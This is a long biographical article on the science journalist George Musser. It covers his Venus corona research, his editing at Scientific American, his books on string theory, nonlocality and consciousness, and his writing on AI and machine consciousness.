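# George Musser: from Scientific American editor to writer on minds and machines

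## Training in planetary science and the years as a magazine editor

George Musser (born 1965) is an American science journalist. He trained in engineering and planetary science, edited space and physics coverage at the monthly magazine Scientific American from 1998 to 2012, and then left the staff to write books. Scientific American's author page, *George Musser*, lists him as a contributing editor and the author of *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation* (2023), about physicists who study consciousness and artificial intelligence (AI). He also writes for Quanta and Nautilus, according to *George Musser*, a contributor's note on the German blog network SciLogs.

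Musser came to AI from outside the field. His account of it has an audience partly because he publishes in magazines whose readers expect a writer to interview the researchers and explain their work without promoting it. Another reason is his experience with physicists, a fair number of whom now work on neural networks and theories of consciousness. He had been interviewing physicists and editing their prose for more than twenty years when ChatGPT appeared.

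Musser studied electrical engineering and mathematics at Brown University, then did graduate work in planetary science at Cornell University on a National Science Foundation fellowship. Astronomy had been a childhood passion, but he told Wade Roush, who ran a journalism fellowship that Musser later held at MIT, that he never looked at the night sky at Cornell because graduate school left him no time. He thought of Cassiopeia as "the McDonald's constellation" because it looked like the Golden Arches (Roush, 2014, *Getting to Know the 2014-15 Knight Science Journalism Fellows*).

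### A model of coronae on Venus

Musser did his thesis work on Venus with Steven Squyres, who later led the science on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, according to *George Musser*, a biography from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. He studied coronae, large ring-shaped structures on the planet's surface. NASA's Magellan orbiter mapped them by radar in the early 1990s, and Squyres, Janes and colleagues (1992) used the new data to describe them in *The morphology and evolution of coronae on Venus*. Coronae are circular to oval and range from under 200 km to at least 1,000 km across. Squyres and colleagues ranked them among the dominant tectonic forms on Venus, which are produced by the bending and breaking of the crust.

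In the usual explanation, a blob of hot rock called a diapir rises through the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, because it is lighter than its surroundings. When it reaches the lithosphere, the stiff outer shell, it pushes up a plateau that eventually sags under its own weight. Janes and Squyres (1995) simulated this last stage in *Viscoelastic relaxation of topographic highs on Venus to produce coronae* and found that a plateau relaxes into the shape Magellan had seen, a raised bowl with a rim around it and a moat outside the rim.

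Musser took the earlier stage, the blob's journey up. Musser and Squyres (1997), in *A coupled thermal-mechanical model for corona formation on Venus*, treated the diapir as a slightly squashed ball rising through a thick fluid towards a rigid lid. The lid exerts drag on the ball as it approaches, and the ball spreads sideways and flattens. Meanwhile it is losing heat. The model estimates that loss with a Nusselt number, the ratio between the heat that a moving fluid carries off and the heat that conduction alone would carry. Cooler rock is denser, so a diapir that loses heat also loses lift, and Musser and Squyres fed the lost lift back into the calculation of the flow. This is the "coupled" in the title. Out came the time a diapir takes to evolve, how flat it gets and how hard it presses on the underside of the lithosphere. (The lid in the model cannot bend, so the calculation yields the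 stresses that would deform the surface and leaves the resulting landforms to work like that of Janes and Squyres.)

They checked these equations against a separate computer simulation, a finite element code that divides the mantle into small cells, and then compared the results with real coronae. They concluded that the diapirs started out with radii of about 30 to 100 km and typically took 30 to 50 million years to evolve. Even the largest would be only 200 km across at the start, so it would have to spread much wider to lie under one of the wider coronae.

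The timescale can also be used to estimate the viscosity of the mantle, or its resistance to flow. In the textbook case of a small sphere in a thick fluid, the sphere rises at a speed proportional to Δρ·g·r²/η, where Δρ is the difference in density, g is gravity, r is the radius and η is the viscosity. The rough size of the diapirs and the time they take to rise can therefore be used to calculate η. Musser and Squyres arrived at an effective viscosity of 10²¹ pascal-seconds, about 10²⁴ times that of water. Assuming an average age of 300 to 500 million years for the surface of Venus, their results were consistent with a roughly constant supply of diapirs over that period. Simple arithmetic then suggests that about a tenth of them would still be moving at any moment.

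Planetary scientists still use rising plumes to explain coronae, but no longer expect them to explain every one. The review *Venus* (2024) describes the origin of coronae as still debated. It lists plumes as a frequent suggestion and notes that differently shaped coronae may be different stages of one process. Live Science's *Bizarre patterns on Venus have scientists puzzled* covers newer three-dimensional models by Anna Gülcher of the University of Freiburg, whose team concluded that the largest coronae do not share a single mechanism. The 1997 paper's account of timing has held up better. *Lava World Recon Possible Tectonic Activity on Venus* (2025), a news report on a study in Science Advances, gives evidence from the old Magellan data that tectonic processes are still shaping coronae. A steady supply of diapirs would be expected to produce such activity, but the evidence does not confirm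 the paper's particular numbers.

### From research to editing

Musser left research in the mid-1990s. When the American Astronomical Society (AAS) Division for Planetary Sciences honoured him in 2010, its citation, preserved on the web page *2018 Prize Recipients*, attributed the decision to a bleak outlook for research funding and an existing interest in writing. The American Institute of Physics (2011) describes the move as more or less accidental and says Musser did not want to go through another winter in upstate New York. The two accounts are compatible, and the second reads like Musser's own joke. Neither institution names the degree he took from Cornell.

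From 1994 to 1998 he edited Mercury, the magazine of the Astronomical Society of the Pacific in San Francisco, along with the society's tutorial series The Universe in the Classroom. In 1998 he moved to Scientific American in New York, where he mainly covered space science, broadly defined. He continued to write about Venus, which he had studied earlier, including short pieces for Scientific American on listening for "venusquakes" and on why the planet has no moon.

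A staff editor at the magazine spends much of their time on other people's articles. Scientific American's *Mark Fischetti*, a profile of one of Musser's former colleagues, describes a senior editor's job there as assigning and editing features and news by journalists and scientists, and writing some as well. Many of the magazine's authors are researchers, so the editor has to find the right specialist, work out the argument and make it clear to outsiders. Musser's biography for a 2019 conference, Metascience 2019's *George Musser*, lists articles he "solicited and edited" among his achievements because some of them appeared in the annual anthologies of the best American science writing.

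The largest of these jobs were single-topic issues. Musser came up with the idea for "A Matter of Time" (September 2002) and was one of its lead editors. The reissue, Scientific American's *A Matter of Time* (2006), ranges from the physics and philosophy of time to clocks, culture, the mind and how to build a time machine. Musser's article in it, "A Hole at the Heart of Physics", is about physicists who cannot find time in their theories and might need philosophers to help. The magazine won the National Magazine Award for a single-topic issue in May 2003, according to Infoplease's *2003 National Magazine Awards*.

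He then coordinated "Crossroads for Planet Earth" (September 2005), on population, poverty and the environment. Grist's *A plan for a bright future beyond 2050* lists Joel Cohen on population, Jeffrey Sachs on extreme poverty, Amory Lovins on energy and Herman Daly on economic growth among the contributors, who would not have agreed about much. Musser wrote the introduction, "The Climax of Humanity", which opens with futures that never arrived, including robots that would do our chores "except when they were organizing rebellions".

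*Planet Earth Challenges* (2005), a post on the Emergic blog, quotes the issue's argument that three long transitions were reaching a critical point together. World population was levelling off and would plateau at about nine billion towards mid-century, extreme poverty was receding, and a larger, richer humanity was pressing harder on the planet's limits. According to the summary of Musser's introduction at Scientific American (2005), the result could be either sustainability or collapse, depending on how people managed the next few decades.

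According to the American Institute of Physics, "Crossroads for Planet Earth" won a Global Media Award, which the Population Institute gives for raising awareness of population issues. It was also a finalist for a National Magazine Award. The American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME, 2006) lists Scientific American as a finalist in the single-topic category, and ASME's *National Magazine Awards 2006 Winners Announced at 40th Anniversary Celebration* (2006) names Time as the winner.

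Musser received his first personal award in 2010, from his former profession. The Division for Planetary Sciences gave him the Jonathan Eberhart Planetary Sciences Journalism Award, which it had created the year before for distinguished popular writing on planetary science. Musser, its second winner, received it for "5 Essential Things to do in Space", an October 2007 article. The five were to monitor Earth's climate, prepare a defence against asteroids, look for life elsewhere, explain how planets form and explore beyond the solar system. In its citation, the division emphasized his research at Cornell and called him a science journalist who is "actually one of 'us'".

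### "Could Time End?"

Musser won the American Institute of Physics prize for an article on the end of time, which appeared in September 2010 in a single-topic issue called "The End". The article is now online as *The Paradox of Time*. According to Scientific American (2011), the editors had debated for almost a decade whether to publish an issue on the science of death. Many wanted one and others thought it too gloomy, until the technology editor, Michael Moyer, widened the theme to endings in general.

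Musser begins with singularities, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that time starts or stops: the big bang, the centre of a black hole, and perhaps a final collapse of the universe. But the theory also predicts that matter there shrinks to a point of zero size, so calculating its density requires dividing by zero. Most physicists take that as a sign that the theory has broken down. Musser compares it to school optics, which ignores the wave nature of light and so predicts that a lens will focus starlight to a spot of infinite brightness. Light's wave nature blurs that spot, and quantum effects should smear out the singularity in a similar way, so time might continue.

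But a time without end also raises problems. The universe gets steadily more disordered, so if it has existed forever, it should be in total disarray by now. An end of time is no easier to explain, because the known laws of physics describe change within time, and a boundary of time would need a new type of law that did not rely on the notion of change. Philosophers had reached the same impasse long before. Aristotle held that every moment is both the end of one period and the start of another, which rules out a last moment.

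Musser avoids the difficulty by treating the end of time as a process. He compares it to the death of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which loses its faculties one by one as an astronaut pulls out its circuit boards. Time also has many features, and if it emerges from something more basic, as life does from lifeless molecules, it could lose them one at a time.

The arrow of time, the difference between past and future, might disappear first. It comes from the drift of matter towards disorder, so once disorder reaches its maximum, nothing distinguishes forward from backward. This step is the least convincing, since Musser says the arrow belongs to matter and not to time itself.

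Duration could disappear next. Musser draws on the Oxford physicist Roger Penrose, who points out that a clock needs something of fixed size or mass as a reference. There were no protons or neutrons until about ten microseconds after the big bang, and particles had no mass until about ten picoseconds after it. In the far future, after the black holes have decayed, most particles will again be massless, and nothing will be able to measure a second. Musser also reports a weakness in this argument, which is that some electrons should survive and could be used to build a clock. Penrose has to suppose that they somehow lose their mass, and admits that he is uncomfortable with this assumption.

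Events could still follow one another as cause and effect without any duration. To remove this causal order, Musser turns to Marc Mars, José Senovilla and Raül Vera, who imagined our universe as a membrane moving through a space of more dimensions. If the membrane moved violently enough, anything on it would need to travel faster than light to advance along it. All processes would stop, and time would become another dimension of space. The inhabitants would notice only that distant galaxies seemed to speed up, which astronomers do observe and usually attribute to dark energy.

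Only the label for when an event happened remains. String theorists who study black holes describe a collapsing star as equivalent to a pattern in a system of particles with one fewer dimension, much as a flat hologram gives an image with depth. When a singularity forms, the pattern dissolves and the extra dimension disappears with it. The time on a falling astronaut's watch depends on the distance from the centre, so the reading becomes meaningless when distance does. The particle system still has its own time, and Musser concedes that nobody yet knows how to write physics without time.

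No single theory predicts this sequence. Penrose's cosmology, the moving membrane and the holographic black hole come from separate groups with different assumptions, and Musser put them in order. The American Institute of Physics praised his discovery of a common theme in research programmes "that are not directly connected". The theme answers the philosophical puzzle well, because it shows how time could conceivably end without a last moment. As physics, it is only as strong as the separate theories. KSL's *Physicists Simulate the End of Time in a Maryland Lab* reports that a laboratory follow-up in 2011 simulated time turning into space, but a simulation is no evidence that the universe will do the same.

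The prize brought $3,000 and an inscribed Windsor chair. The September 2010 issue, "The End," was a finalist in its category, and Scientific American's *From the Editor* lists it among the three issues for which the magazine won the 2011 National Magazine Award for General Excellence. Later biographies credit Musser with a share in two National Magazine Awards, which is consistent with the prizes of 2003 and 2011.

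### Leaving the staff

Musser left Scientific American in 2012. Knight Science Journalism at MIT's *Announcing 2014–2015 Knight Fellows* (2014) dates his time as senior editor for space science to 1998–2012 and says he then gave up the full-time job to concentrate on books. His first book, a guide to string theory, had come out in 2008. No source gives the month he left, but it was probably in the second half of the year. KITP's biography calls him a senior staff editor in connection with a residency that ran from 19 March to 18 May 2012, and in his closing remarks there he mentions blog posts still "to be written from the office".

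The publisher Simon & Schuster says he was a senior editor for fifteen years, which is right only if 1998 and 2012 both count as full years.

By May 2014, when MIT announced the fellowship, he was a contributing editor, a title he has kept. A contributing editor is typically a freelance writer with a standing tie to the magazine, while a staff editor draws a salary to commission and edit articles. He therefore wrote his later Scientific American articles on language models as a freelancer, and he also sells his reporting to other magazines.

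## Books on string theory and nonlocality, and the year at MIT

Musser wrote his first book, *The Complete Idiot's Guide to String Theory* (2008), for general readers while he was still on the magazine's staff. According to Roush, he saved up enough vacation time to write it. String theory is an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces with a single theory. Its basic objects are tiny strings, and each kind of particle corresponds to a different way a string can vibrate. The mathematics works only if space has more dimensions than the three we know.

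His second book, *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2015), took several years. It is about nonlocality, the apparent ability of things to affect or match one another with nothing passing through the space between them. The best-known case is entanglement, a link between quantum particles that correlates their measured results however far apart the particles are.

### Residencies in Singapore and Santa Barbara

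Musser already had a contract for the book when he arrived at the Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) in Singapore on 13 October 2011. The centre had just started a programme for writers and other creative people, and he spent two months there as writer-in-residence. News of his prize for "Could Time End?" came the day after he arrived. He told CQT (2011) that nonlocality is a failure of the classical picture of space and time, and therefore "a window into the deep nature of space and time". He also wanted to show how physicists approach such a problem. The book's provisional title was *Space: The Final Frontier*.

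He spent the following spring at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. In his report to the institute, he listed formal interviews with 14 researchers, informal chats with about twice as many, 65 scientific papers read or skimmed, and 17 talks in a programme called "Bits, Branes, and Black Holes". He filled seven notebooks, which he expected to form the core of several chapters.

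### An entanglement experiment in the basement

Musser had written about entanglement many times before he saw it, on a trip to Colgate University in August 2011. He found this "mildly embarrassing", he writes in Scientific American's *George and John's Excellent Adventures in Quantum Entanglement, Part Two*. In early 2013 he tried to produce it at home. The cheapest kit he knew of cost €20,000. His own version cost a few hundred dollars and was "so simple that it barely works", he writes in Scientific American's *How to Build Your Own Quantum Entanglement Experiment, Part 1 (of 2)*.

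The source was an $80 disk of radioactive sodium-22. The sodium gives off positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. When a positron meets an electron, the two annihilate and produce two entangled gamma-ray photons that fly off in opposite directions. Musser put a Geiger counter on either side of the disk and used an iPad app to count how often both clicked at once. He took the idea from experiments done in 1948 by physicists who had not thought of their work as being about entanglement.

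First he had to show that the photons came in pairs. With the counters facing each other, each clicked about 900 times a minute, and they clicked together about four times a minute. Some unrelated clicks coincide by chance, but this was about 40% more than chance would produce. The excess disappeared when he moved one counter 45° out of line, so he was detecting one or two real pairs a minute.

Entanglement was harder to show. The two photons in a pair have polarizations (the direction in which a light wave vibrates) at right angles to each other, so they should tend to scatter off a piece of metal in perpendicular directions. Musser placed an aluminium cube on each side of the source and compared the counts with the detectors parallel and perpendicular. The perpendicular count was higher, but the difference could have been a fluke. He then put the source in a lead can with a hole in each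 end, to block stray radiation. The perpendicular count was still higher, though he was now detecting at best one entangled pair every 20 minutes. He calls the result a "suggestive demonstration" in Scientific American's *How to Build Your Own Quantum Entanglement Experiment, Part 2 (of 2)* and warns that some subtle bias could explain it.

Even a much stronger signal would not have ruled out the possibility that the photons had fixed polarizations from the moment they were created, in which case the match would be no more mysterious than a pair of gloves. Ruling that out requires comparing other angles as well. Musser points readers to a 1972 dissertation by Leonard Kasday, who refined the same kind of apparatus enough to make those comparisons.

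### The Knight fellowship

Musser was a Knight Science Journalism fellow at MIT for the academic year 2014–15. The fellowship gives working journalists nine months away from deadlines to study. According to Farm Radio's *Call for applications* (2014), fellows in his year would draw up their own study plans, attend courses at MIT and Harvard and interview faculty members, and the fellowship would cover a living stipend, tuition and health insurance. It also included field trips and workshops on skills such as audio storytelling, according to Slice of MIT's *Science Journalists Sharpen Their Edge at MIT*. Knight Science Journalism at MIT's *Knight Science Journalism Academic-Year Fellowship* gives the current terms, under which fellows audit their courses and must take at least one in science each semester.

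The programme announced a class of twelve, including a medical producer from the BBC and the Seattle Times's marijuana reporter. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian who headed the MIT programme in science, technology and society, was among those who welcomed them at their orientation in August 2014. Musser had already worked with Kaiser on a Scientific American video about entanglement. Roush wrote in a letter about the orientation that Musser was about to publish his second book, but it did not come out for another fourteen months. The MIT accounts do not list the courses Musser chose.

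That winter an interviewer from MIT asked Musser what advice he had for a student interested in science journalism. "Don't 'go into' science journalism," he answered, in an exchange that Knight Science Journalism at MIT reprinted. He meant that students who wanted to write about science should start writing and continue if it suited them, rather than set out to enter a profession. Roush, the programme's acting director, liked the answer but thought it modest about the years of work behind a career like Musser's.

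### From Greek atoms to Einstein's objection

*Spooky Action at a Distance* came out on 3 November 2015. Much of it is history, because Musser wants readers to see that physicists have changed their minds about locality before.

The Greek atomists held that the world consists of small bodies moving through empty space, which affect one another only when they collide. This picture is local, meaning that one thing can influence another only by touching it or through a chain of things that touch. Under Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, every body pulls on every other instantly, across any distance, with nothing tangible in between. Newton's contemporaries viewed this with great suspicion, *Making space for nonlocality* (Millen, 2016) notes, but eighteenth-century natural philosophers came to accept it. Musser writes that "they were for locality until they were against it," in a passage quoted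 on the complete review's page for *Spooky Action at a Distance*.

Physicists then returned to locality. In the nineteenth century Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell explained electricity and magnetism with fields, which fill space and pass an influence from each point to the next. Einstein's general theory of relativity did the same for gravity. According to the theory, if the Sun vanished, the Earth would stay in its orbit for about eight minutes, the time the change would take to arrive at the speed of light.

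Einstein had good reason to be troubled by quantum physics, and Musser dates Einstein's first worries to 1909. In Science Friday's *In the Quantum World, Physics Gets Philosophical* (2016), Musser compares entangled particles to a pair of magic coins. Each lands heads or tails at random, yet the two always land the same way, even on opposite sides of the galaxy. Einstein saw two possible explanations, which Musser sets out in Scientific American's *George and John's Excellent Adventures in Quantum Entanglement*. Either the particles carry their results from the start, or one of them influences the other across the distance between them. Einstein dismissed the second as "spooky action at a distance". He concluded that quantum theory was incomplete, because it does not include results fixed in advance.

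### Bell's theorem with three settings

In the 1960s the physicist John Bell found a way to test Einstein's preferred explanation. A simple version of the argument needs only three settings and a little counting.

A source sends out two entangled photons in opposite directions, each toward a polarizing filter. An experimenter at each filter turns it to 0°, 60° or 120°, choosing at random and independently of the other experimenter. Each photon either passes through its filter or stops. Whenever the experimenters choose the same angle, either both photons pass or both stop.

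Suppose the photons carry a fixed list of answers, one for each angle. Both must carry the same list, because otherwise they would sometimes give different answers when the angles match. With two possible answers for each of the three angles, there are eight possible lists.

- Two of the lists give the same answer for all three angles. Photons with such a list always agree, whatever the settings.
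- The other six lists give one answer twice and the other answer once, for example pass at 0°, pass at 60° and stop at 120°. There are three ways to choose two different angles. The photons agree for 0° and 60° and disagree for 0° and 120° and for 60° and 120°, so they agree one third of the time.

If photons carry fixed instructions, they must agree at least a third of the time when the settings differ, because every list of instructions gives at least that rate of agreement, and so does any mixture of lists.

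Quantum theory predicts fewer agreements. For these photons, the probability of agreement is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two filters. When the filters match, θ is zero and the probability is 1. When they differ, θ is 60° or 120°, and the probability is one quarter in both cases. Out of 1,200 pairs measured at different settings, fixed instructions would give at least 400 agreements on average, whereas quantum theory predicts 300.

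Musser uses a different version in the text that accompanies his video. He and his colleague John Matson each have two settings, which makes four combinations, and their photons have to agree in three of them and disagree in the fourth. Fixed instructions can't meet all four requirements, because photons that agree in the first three combinations must also agree in the fourth. The best possible score with fixed instructions is therefore 75%, while entangled photons score about 85%.

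Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly supported quantum theory, and Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for such work.

The link cannot be used to send a message faster than light, because neither experimenter controls the result. If the two experimenters, Alice and Bob, both set their filters to 0°, both photons pass half the time and both stop half the time, so Bob's photon passes in 50% of cases. If Alice chooses 60° while Bob stays at 0°, both photons pass in one eighth of cases, and Bob's passes while Alice's stops in another three eighths, so Bob's total is again 50%. Whatever Alice chooses, Bob sees random results with no trace of her choice. The pattern appears only when they compare their lists, and to do that one of them has to send a list by ordinary means, no faster than light. "You can't build an ansible," Musser told Science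 Friday, using the science-fiction word for an instant transmitter.

### Does Bell's theorem show that nature is nonlocal?

Some physicists do not accept that conclusion. Zeilinger told Musser that "locality is not the problem" and blamed realism, the idea that particles have real properties before anyone measures them. Shohini Ghose, a quantum physicist who appeared with Musser on Science Friday, said that either everything has nonlocal connections, or we keep locality and accept that there is no reality until someone observes it. Millen, an experimental physicist, objects that Musser gives this side of Bell's work surprisingly little space.

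A good reply to Zeilinger, however, is that the argument with the three settings derives the photons' fixed answers rather than assuming them. If nothing Alice does can affect Bob's photon, and the photons agree every time the angles match, then the answers must have existed beforehand. Giving up realism in Zeilinger's sense does not explain the perfect agreement, so anyone who wants to keep locality has to give up something more basic as well.

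Musser mentions some alternatives to nonlocality. In a theory of parallel universes, each measurement has both results, so there is no single pair of results to explain. If messages can reach the past, the photons could carry instructions suited to the angles the experimenters will later choose. Both options are coherent but at least as strange as spooky action. Musser's claim that "there's no way to avoid the weirdness altogether" is therefore safer than the claim that Bell proved nature nonlocal.

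### Space as something built

Musser himself questions the distance between the particles. He told Science Friday that they behave as though they were "actually co-located". If distance is not a basic feature of the world, nothing has to cross it. He added that this is one interpretation among several.

Entanglement alone would be weak support for such a large claim, so Musser also looks for nonlocality elsewhere in physics. He told Sarah Lewin, in *'Spooky Action at a Distance' Author George Musser Talks Physics Loopholes*, that black holes were what really prompted the book. General relativity implies that whatever falls into a black hole ends up deep inside. But information about it cannot vanish according to quantum theory, and many physicists think it must leak back out from the surface. The same information then seems to be in two places at once, which is a contradiction only if the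 two places are truly distinct. Another clue is that the universe looks much the same in every direction. Nonlocal links between everything at the very beginning might explain this uniformity, although most cosmologists favor a burst of rapid expansion as the explanation.

Quantum graphity, one of the theories in the book, gives a fairly concrete picture of a world without space. It describes the universe as a network of points and links, in which the distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest route. In the hot early universe every point is linked to every other, so everything is one step from everything else, and "near" and "far" mean nothing. As the universe cools, most of the links switch off, leaving a sparse, regular grid in which some points are many steps apart. On a large scale the grid looks like ordinary space. Musser likens this to LEGO bricks that can be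 assembled into either space or something that isn't space. He writes that in most proposed unified theories the great majority of the universe's possible states are nonspatial.

In some of these theories, entanglement holds space together. "Today, physicists think it might be what creates space," Musser writes. This is the boldest claim in the book and the one with the least evidence. Experiments have confirmed the correlations that Bell studied, but none has confirmed a theory in which space emerges. Standard quantum theory, which assumes ordinary space, also predicts the figure of one quarter, so the experiments give no particular reason to prefer Musser's reading over its rivals.

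### Reviews

The book did well with general reviewers. Kirkus Reviews (2015) praised its "brio and dash", and the complete review gave it a B+ as an accessible overview. In the Wall Street Journal, John Gribbin called it important but tough going, and said Musser did not always succeed in making the ideas comprehensible. It also reached the longlist for PEN's E. O. Wilson prize for science writing in 2016, according to Open Road Media's *Spooky Action at a Distance*.

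Reviewers from physics also liked it, but had reservations about the last part. *Book review* (2015), on the physics blog Backreaction, whose author knew Musser, recommends it as "a great book". The reviewer had once organized a workshop on nonlocality where no two people agreed on what the word meant. But the review complains that in the last part Musser runs through one research programme after another without mentioning their shortcomings, so readers might wrongly think they are all related. Millen found the same chapters "rather jumbled", covering theories too quickly to inform anyone. He thought Musser stretched some metaphors too far, especially in comparing entanglement with love, but found few incorrect statements.

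The complaint about unrelated theories applies to Musser's basic method. When experts disagree, he told Lewin, he looks for something they are all saying without realizing it, and here he decided they all found something "off" in the classical idea of space and time. He had put together "Could Time End?" in much the same way, and the book has the same weakness. A shared theme helps readers through a confusing field but is not evidence for the theories. Musser does report the researchers' own doubts. Fotini Markopoulou, one of the physicists behind quantum graphity, told him she felt "more discouraged than encouraged", and she left physics for industrial design.

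## The turn to consciousness and AI, 2016 to 2023

Less than four months after *Spooky Action at a Distance* came out, Musser published "Consciousness Creep", an essay on conscious machines. It appeared in the online magazine Aeon on 24 February 2016, according to ArtsJournal's *How Would We Even Know If Our Machines Achieved Consciousness?* (2016). Musser argued that people might fail to notice when a machine becomes conscious, although they usually imagine that it would make itself known quickly and disastrously.

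Afflictor's *Could Our Machines Have Become Self-Aware Without Our Even Knowing It?* reprints the opening, in which Musser suggests that machines might already have minds in some unfamiliar form. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had speculated in 2012 that the web might be sentient, and Musser takes up Koch's question, "By what signs shall we recognise its consciousness?" He writes that the first aliens humans meet "will probably not be from some other planet" and calls for a consciousness detector.

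Consciousness here means the ability to experience anything at all. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) distinguishes it from sentience, which requires pleasures and pains, and from self-awareness, which requires knowing that one is having an experience. Musser's essay moves between consciousness and self-awareness, but the difference matters for his argument because a machine that had experiences without knowing it had them, which is possible, would have nothing to report.

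Some of the tests in the essay look at what a system can do, and another looks at how it is built. Raúl Arrabales, who devised one of them, lists them in *A better way to test for consciousness?* (2016). His ConsScale ranks machines by their cognitive development. The engineer Pentti Haikonen stresses inner speech. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi ignores behaviour and measures how tightly a system's parts work together. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the problem that groups might be conscious as wholes. In a comment on Conscious Robots, Haikonen objected that inner speech is only a possible sign of consciousness. He said the one real requirement is that things feel like something to the system, which is also the hardest to prove in anyone but oneself.

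Musser also discusses "zombies", which getAbstract's *Consciousness Creep* describes as dumb machines that are good at looking conscious. They are a serious problem for any behavioural test, because an engineer who knows the test can build a machine to pass it. Even without such an engineer, a language model will describe feelings whether or not it has any, because it learns from text by people who describe theirs. Tononi's approach avoids this problem, but its results are only as reliable as the theory behind them.

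### Articles on learning machines and the physics of minds

Musser's freelance work moved in the same direction, starting from physics. His *Job One for Quantum Computers* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) reports on attempts to run neural networks on quantum computers. A neural network is a web of simple units, or "neurons", whose connections adjust by trial and error. An ordinary computer stores these connections as a huge table of numbers. A quantum computer can store the table very compactly because each added quantum bit doubles the capacity, so two bits hold four numbers and three hold eight. A single operation acts on all the numbers at once.

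Getting numbers in and out of a quantum computer is difficult. Loading 16 numbers still takes 16 operations, and reading the machine returns one number at random and destroys the rest. Musser describes a team that used a quantum processor to look for signs of the Higgs boson in particle collisions. The processor picked out 16 useful signals from 36 candidates and needed less data than the standard methods, but it was no faster than a classical machine. He says the field's major unresolved question is whether a classical computer could match a quantum one in the special cases where the quantum one does well. One of the promising cases in the article was recommending films or products to customers. Within six months, Ewin Tang, a student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had found a classical method for that task that removed the exponential quantum advantage.

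"Artificial Imagination" (May 2019), now online as Scientific American's *Machine Learning Gets a Bit More Humanlike*, is about ordinary neural networks, without any quantum physics. Musser explains three techniques, the most surprising of which is meta-learning, or learning to learn. Trainers show a network five pictures of dogs, one per breed, and test it on a sixth picture. It does badly. They erase what it learned and adjust its starting point so that it would have done slightly better. They repeat this with cats, cars and hats. The network never masters any of these, but its final starting point lets it learn five species of bird almost immediately. In another example, a four-legged robot that had practised running in various directions prepared for its next task by running in place.

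Another technique, disentanglement, aims to give a network one internal variable for each independent feature of the world. Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind showed a network hearts, squares and ovals of different sizes, positions and angles. They first restricted it to a single variable, which it used for position. As they loosened the restriction, it added the other features. The researchers knew the right answer because they had created the images, which Musser points out is not the case in real life. The third technique sets a network that makes images against one that tries to spot fakes.

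Musser ended the article with consciousness. He wrote that nobody knows what it is, but that it has something to do with building models of the world and of oneself, an ability AI systems also need. He thought a conscious machine seemed "far off" but wondered whether these techniques might be first steps toward one.

He had approached the mind through physics in a 2017 essay for Nautilus, "Neuroscience Weighs in on Physics' Biggest Questions". Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, uses a calculation to dispute physicists' general assumption that all the real causes are among the particles and that descriptions in terms of brains or gases are convenient approximations.

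In a system with four states, suppose the first always leads back to itself and each of the other three leads at random to any of those three. If all four are equally likely at the start, finding the system in the first state leaves only one possible next state, which gives 2 bits of information. Finding it in one of the others rules out only one possibility in four, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. The average is 0.8 bits. If the three are treated as a single state, the system has two states that each lead back to themselves, and knowing the present state gives a full bit. The coarser description is more informative, and Musser credits the higher level with the extra 0.2 bits, or 20 percent of the system's "causal oomph".

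But the gain depends on how Hoel sets the odds. He treats the two coarse states as equally likely, though one of them combines three of the original four. If the odds stay at three to one, the coarse description also has 0.8 bits, so there is no gain. Musser reports a different worry, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, that Hoel's measure does not separate causation from correlation.

Musser's short book *Emergence in Condensed Matter and Quantum Gravity* (Springer, 2022) takes up the same theme but does not discuss minds. It is a non-technical survey of how large numbers of particles organize into phases such as ice and steam, and of the proposal that space and time are a phase of something more fundamental.

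### How *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation* began

Musser describes how his book on consciousness began in *George Musser—Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation*, written for the National Association of Science Writers. His previous editor had moved on and handed him to a colleague, who asked him over coffee in 2018 what he was working on. Musser said he was fascinated by the convergence of physics, neuroscience, philosophy of mind and AI. Many physicists had told him they needed help from the other fields, because they had to understand observers to understand observations. He hesitated to propose a book without a story arc, but the new editor thought the exploration mattered more than the ending.

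Money was harder to find. The Sloan Foundation, which gives grants for science books, wanted a sample chapter, but Musser expected to be halfway through the project by the time he had one. The Fetzer Franklin Fund gave him a Pioneers Award, which paid for his reporting trips. He considers such trips vital because many of his ideas come from offhand remarks over lunch. In June and July 2023, shortly before the book was published, he was a visiting fellow at LMU Munich's Center for Advanced Studies, at the invitation of the physicist Daniele Oriti.

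The book came out on 7 November 2023. Early reviews had concentrated on quantum physics, and Musser hoped readers would also get something out of the discussion of AI. He wrote that it is hard to say anything definitive about safety or bias "unless we know how these systems work", and he thought physicists could help with that.

### The inside/outside problem

What Musser calls the inside/outside problem connects the book's topics. In the abstract for a 2025 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, he defines it as a tension between the third-person description that physical science seeks and "the first-person perspective of an embedded observer".

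Quantum measurement is one example. Viewed from the outside, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of here and there, but an observer inside the system always finds it in one place. The textbook account is that the superposition "collapses" when someone observes it, without defining what counts as an observation. In his 2017 essay Musser called it a great mystery that anyone had ever taken this account seriously, but he went on to explore the idea that consciousness causes the collapse. The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have worked on a version in which a system collapses faster the more tightly its parts are connected. This version is testable in principle. A bacterium has far more internal connections than a speck of dust of the same size and mass, so it should resist superposition more strongly.

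Publishers Weekly, in its review of Musser's *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation*, treats it as settled that "sentient observers" affect where particles are, but this is only one interpretation of quantum physics, and a minority one. In the many-worlds interpretation, the theory of parallel universes, nothing collapses, and each copy of the observer sees one of the results. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, and Ian Phillips, a philosopher, who reviewed the book for *Science*, complain that Musser calls such views incoherent without doing enough to show it. Their complaint matters because the inside/outside problem is much less pressing in quantum physics if many worlds is right. The theory still has to explain why an observer sees one result, but it can do so without a special account of minds.

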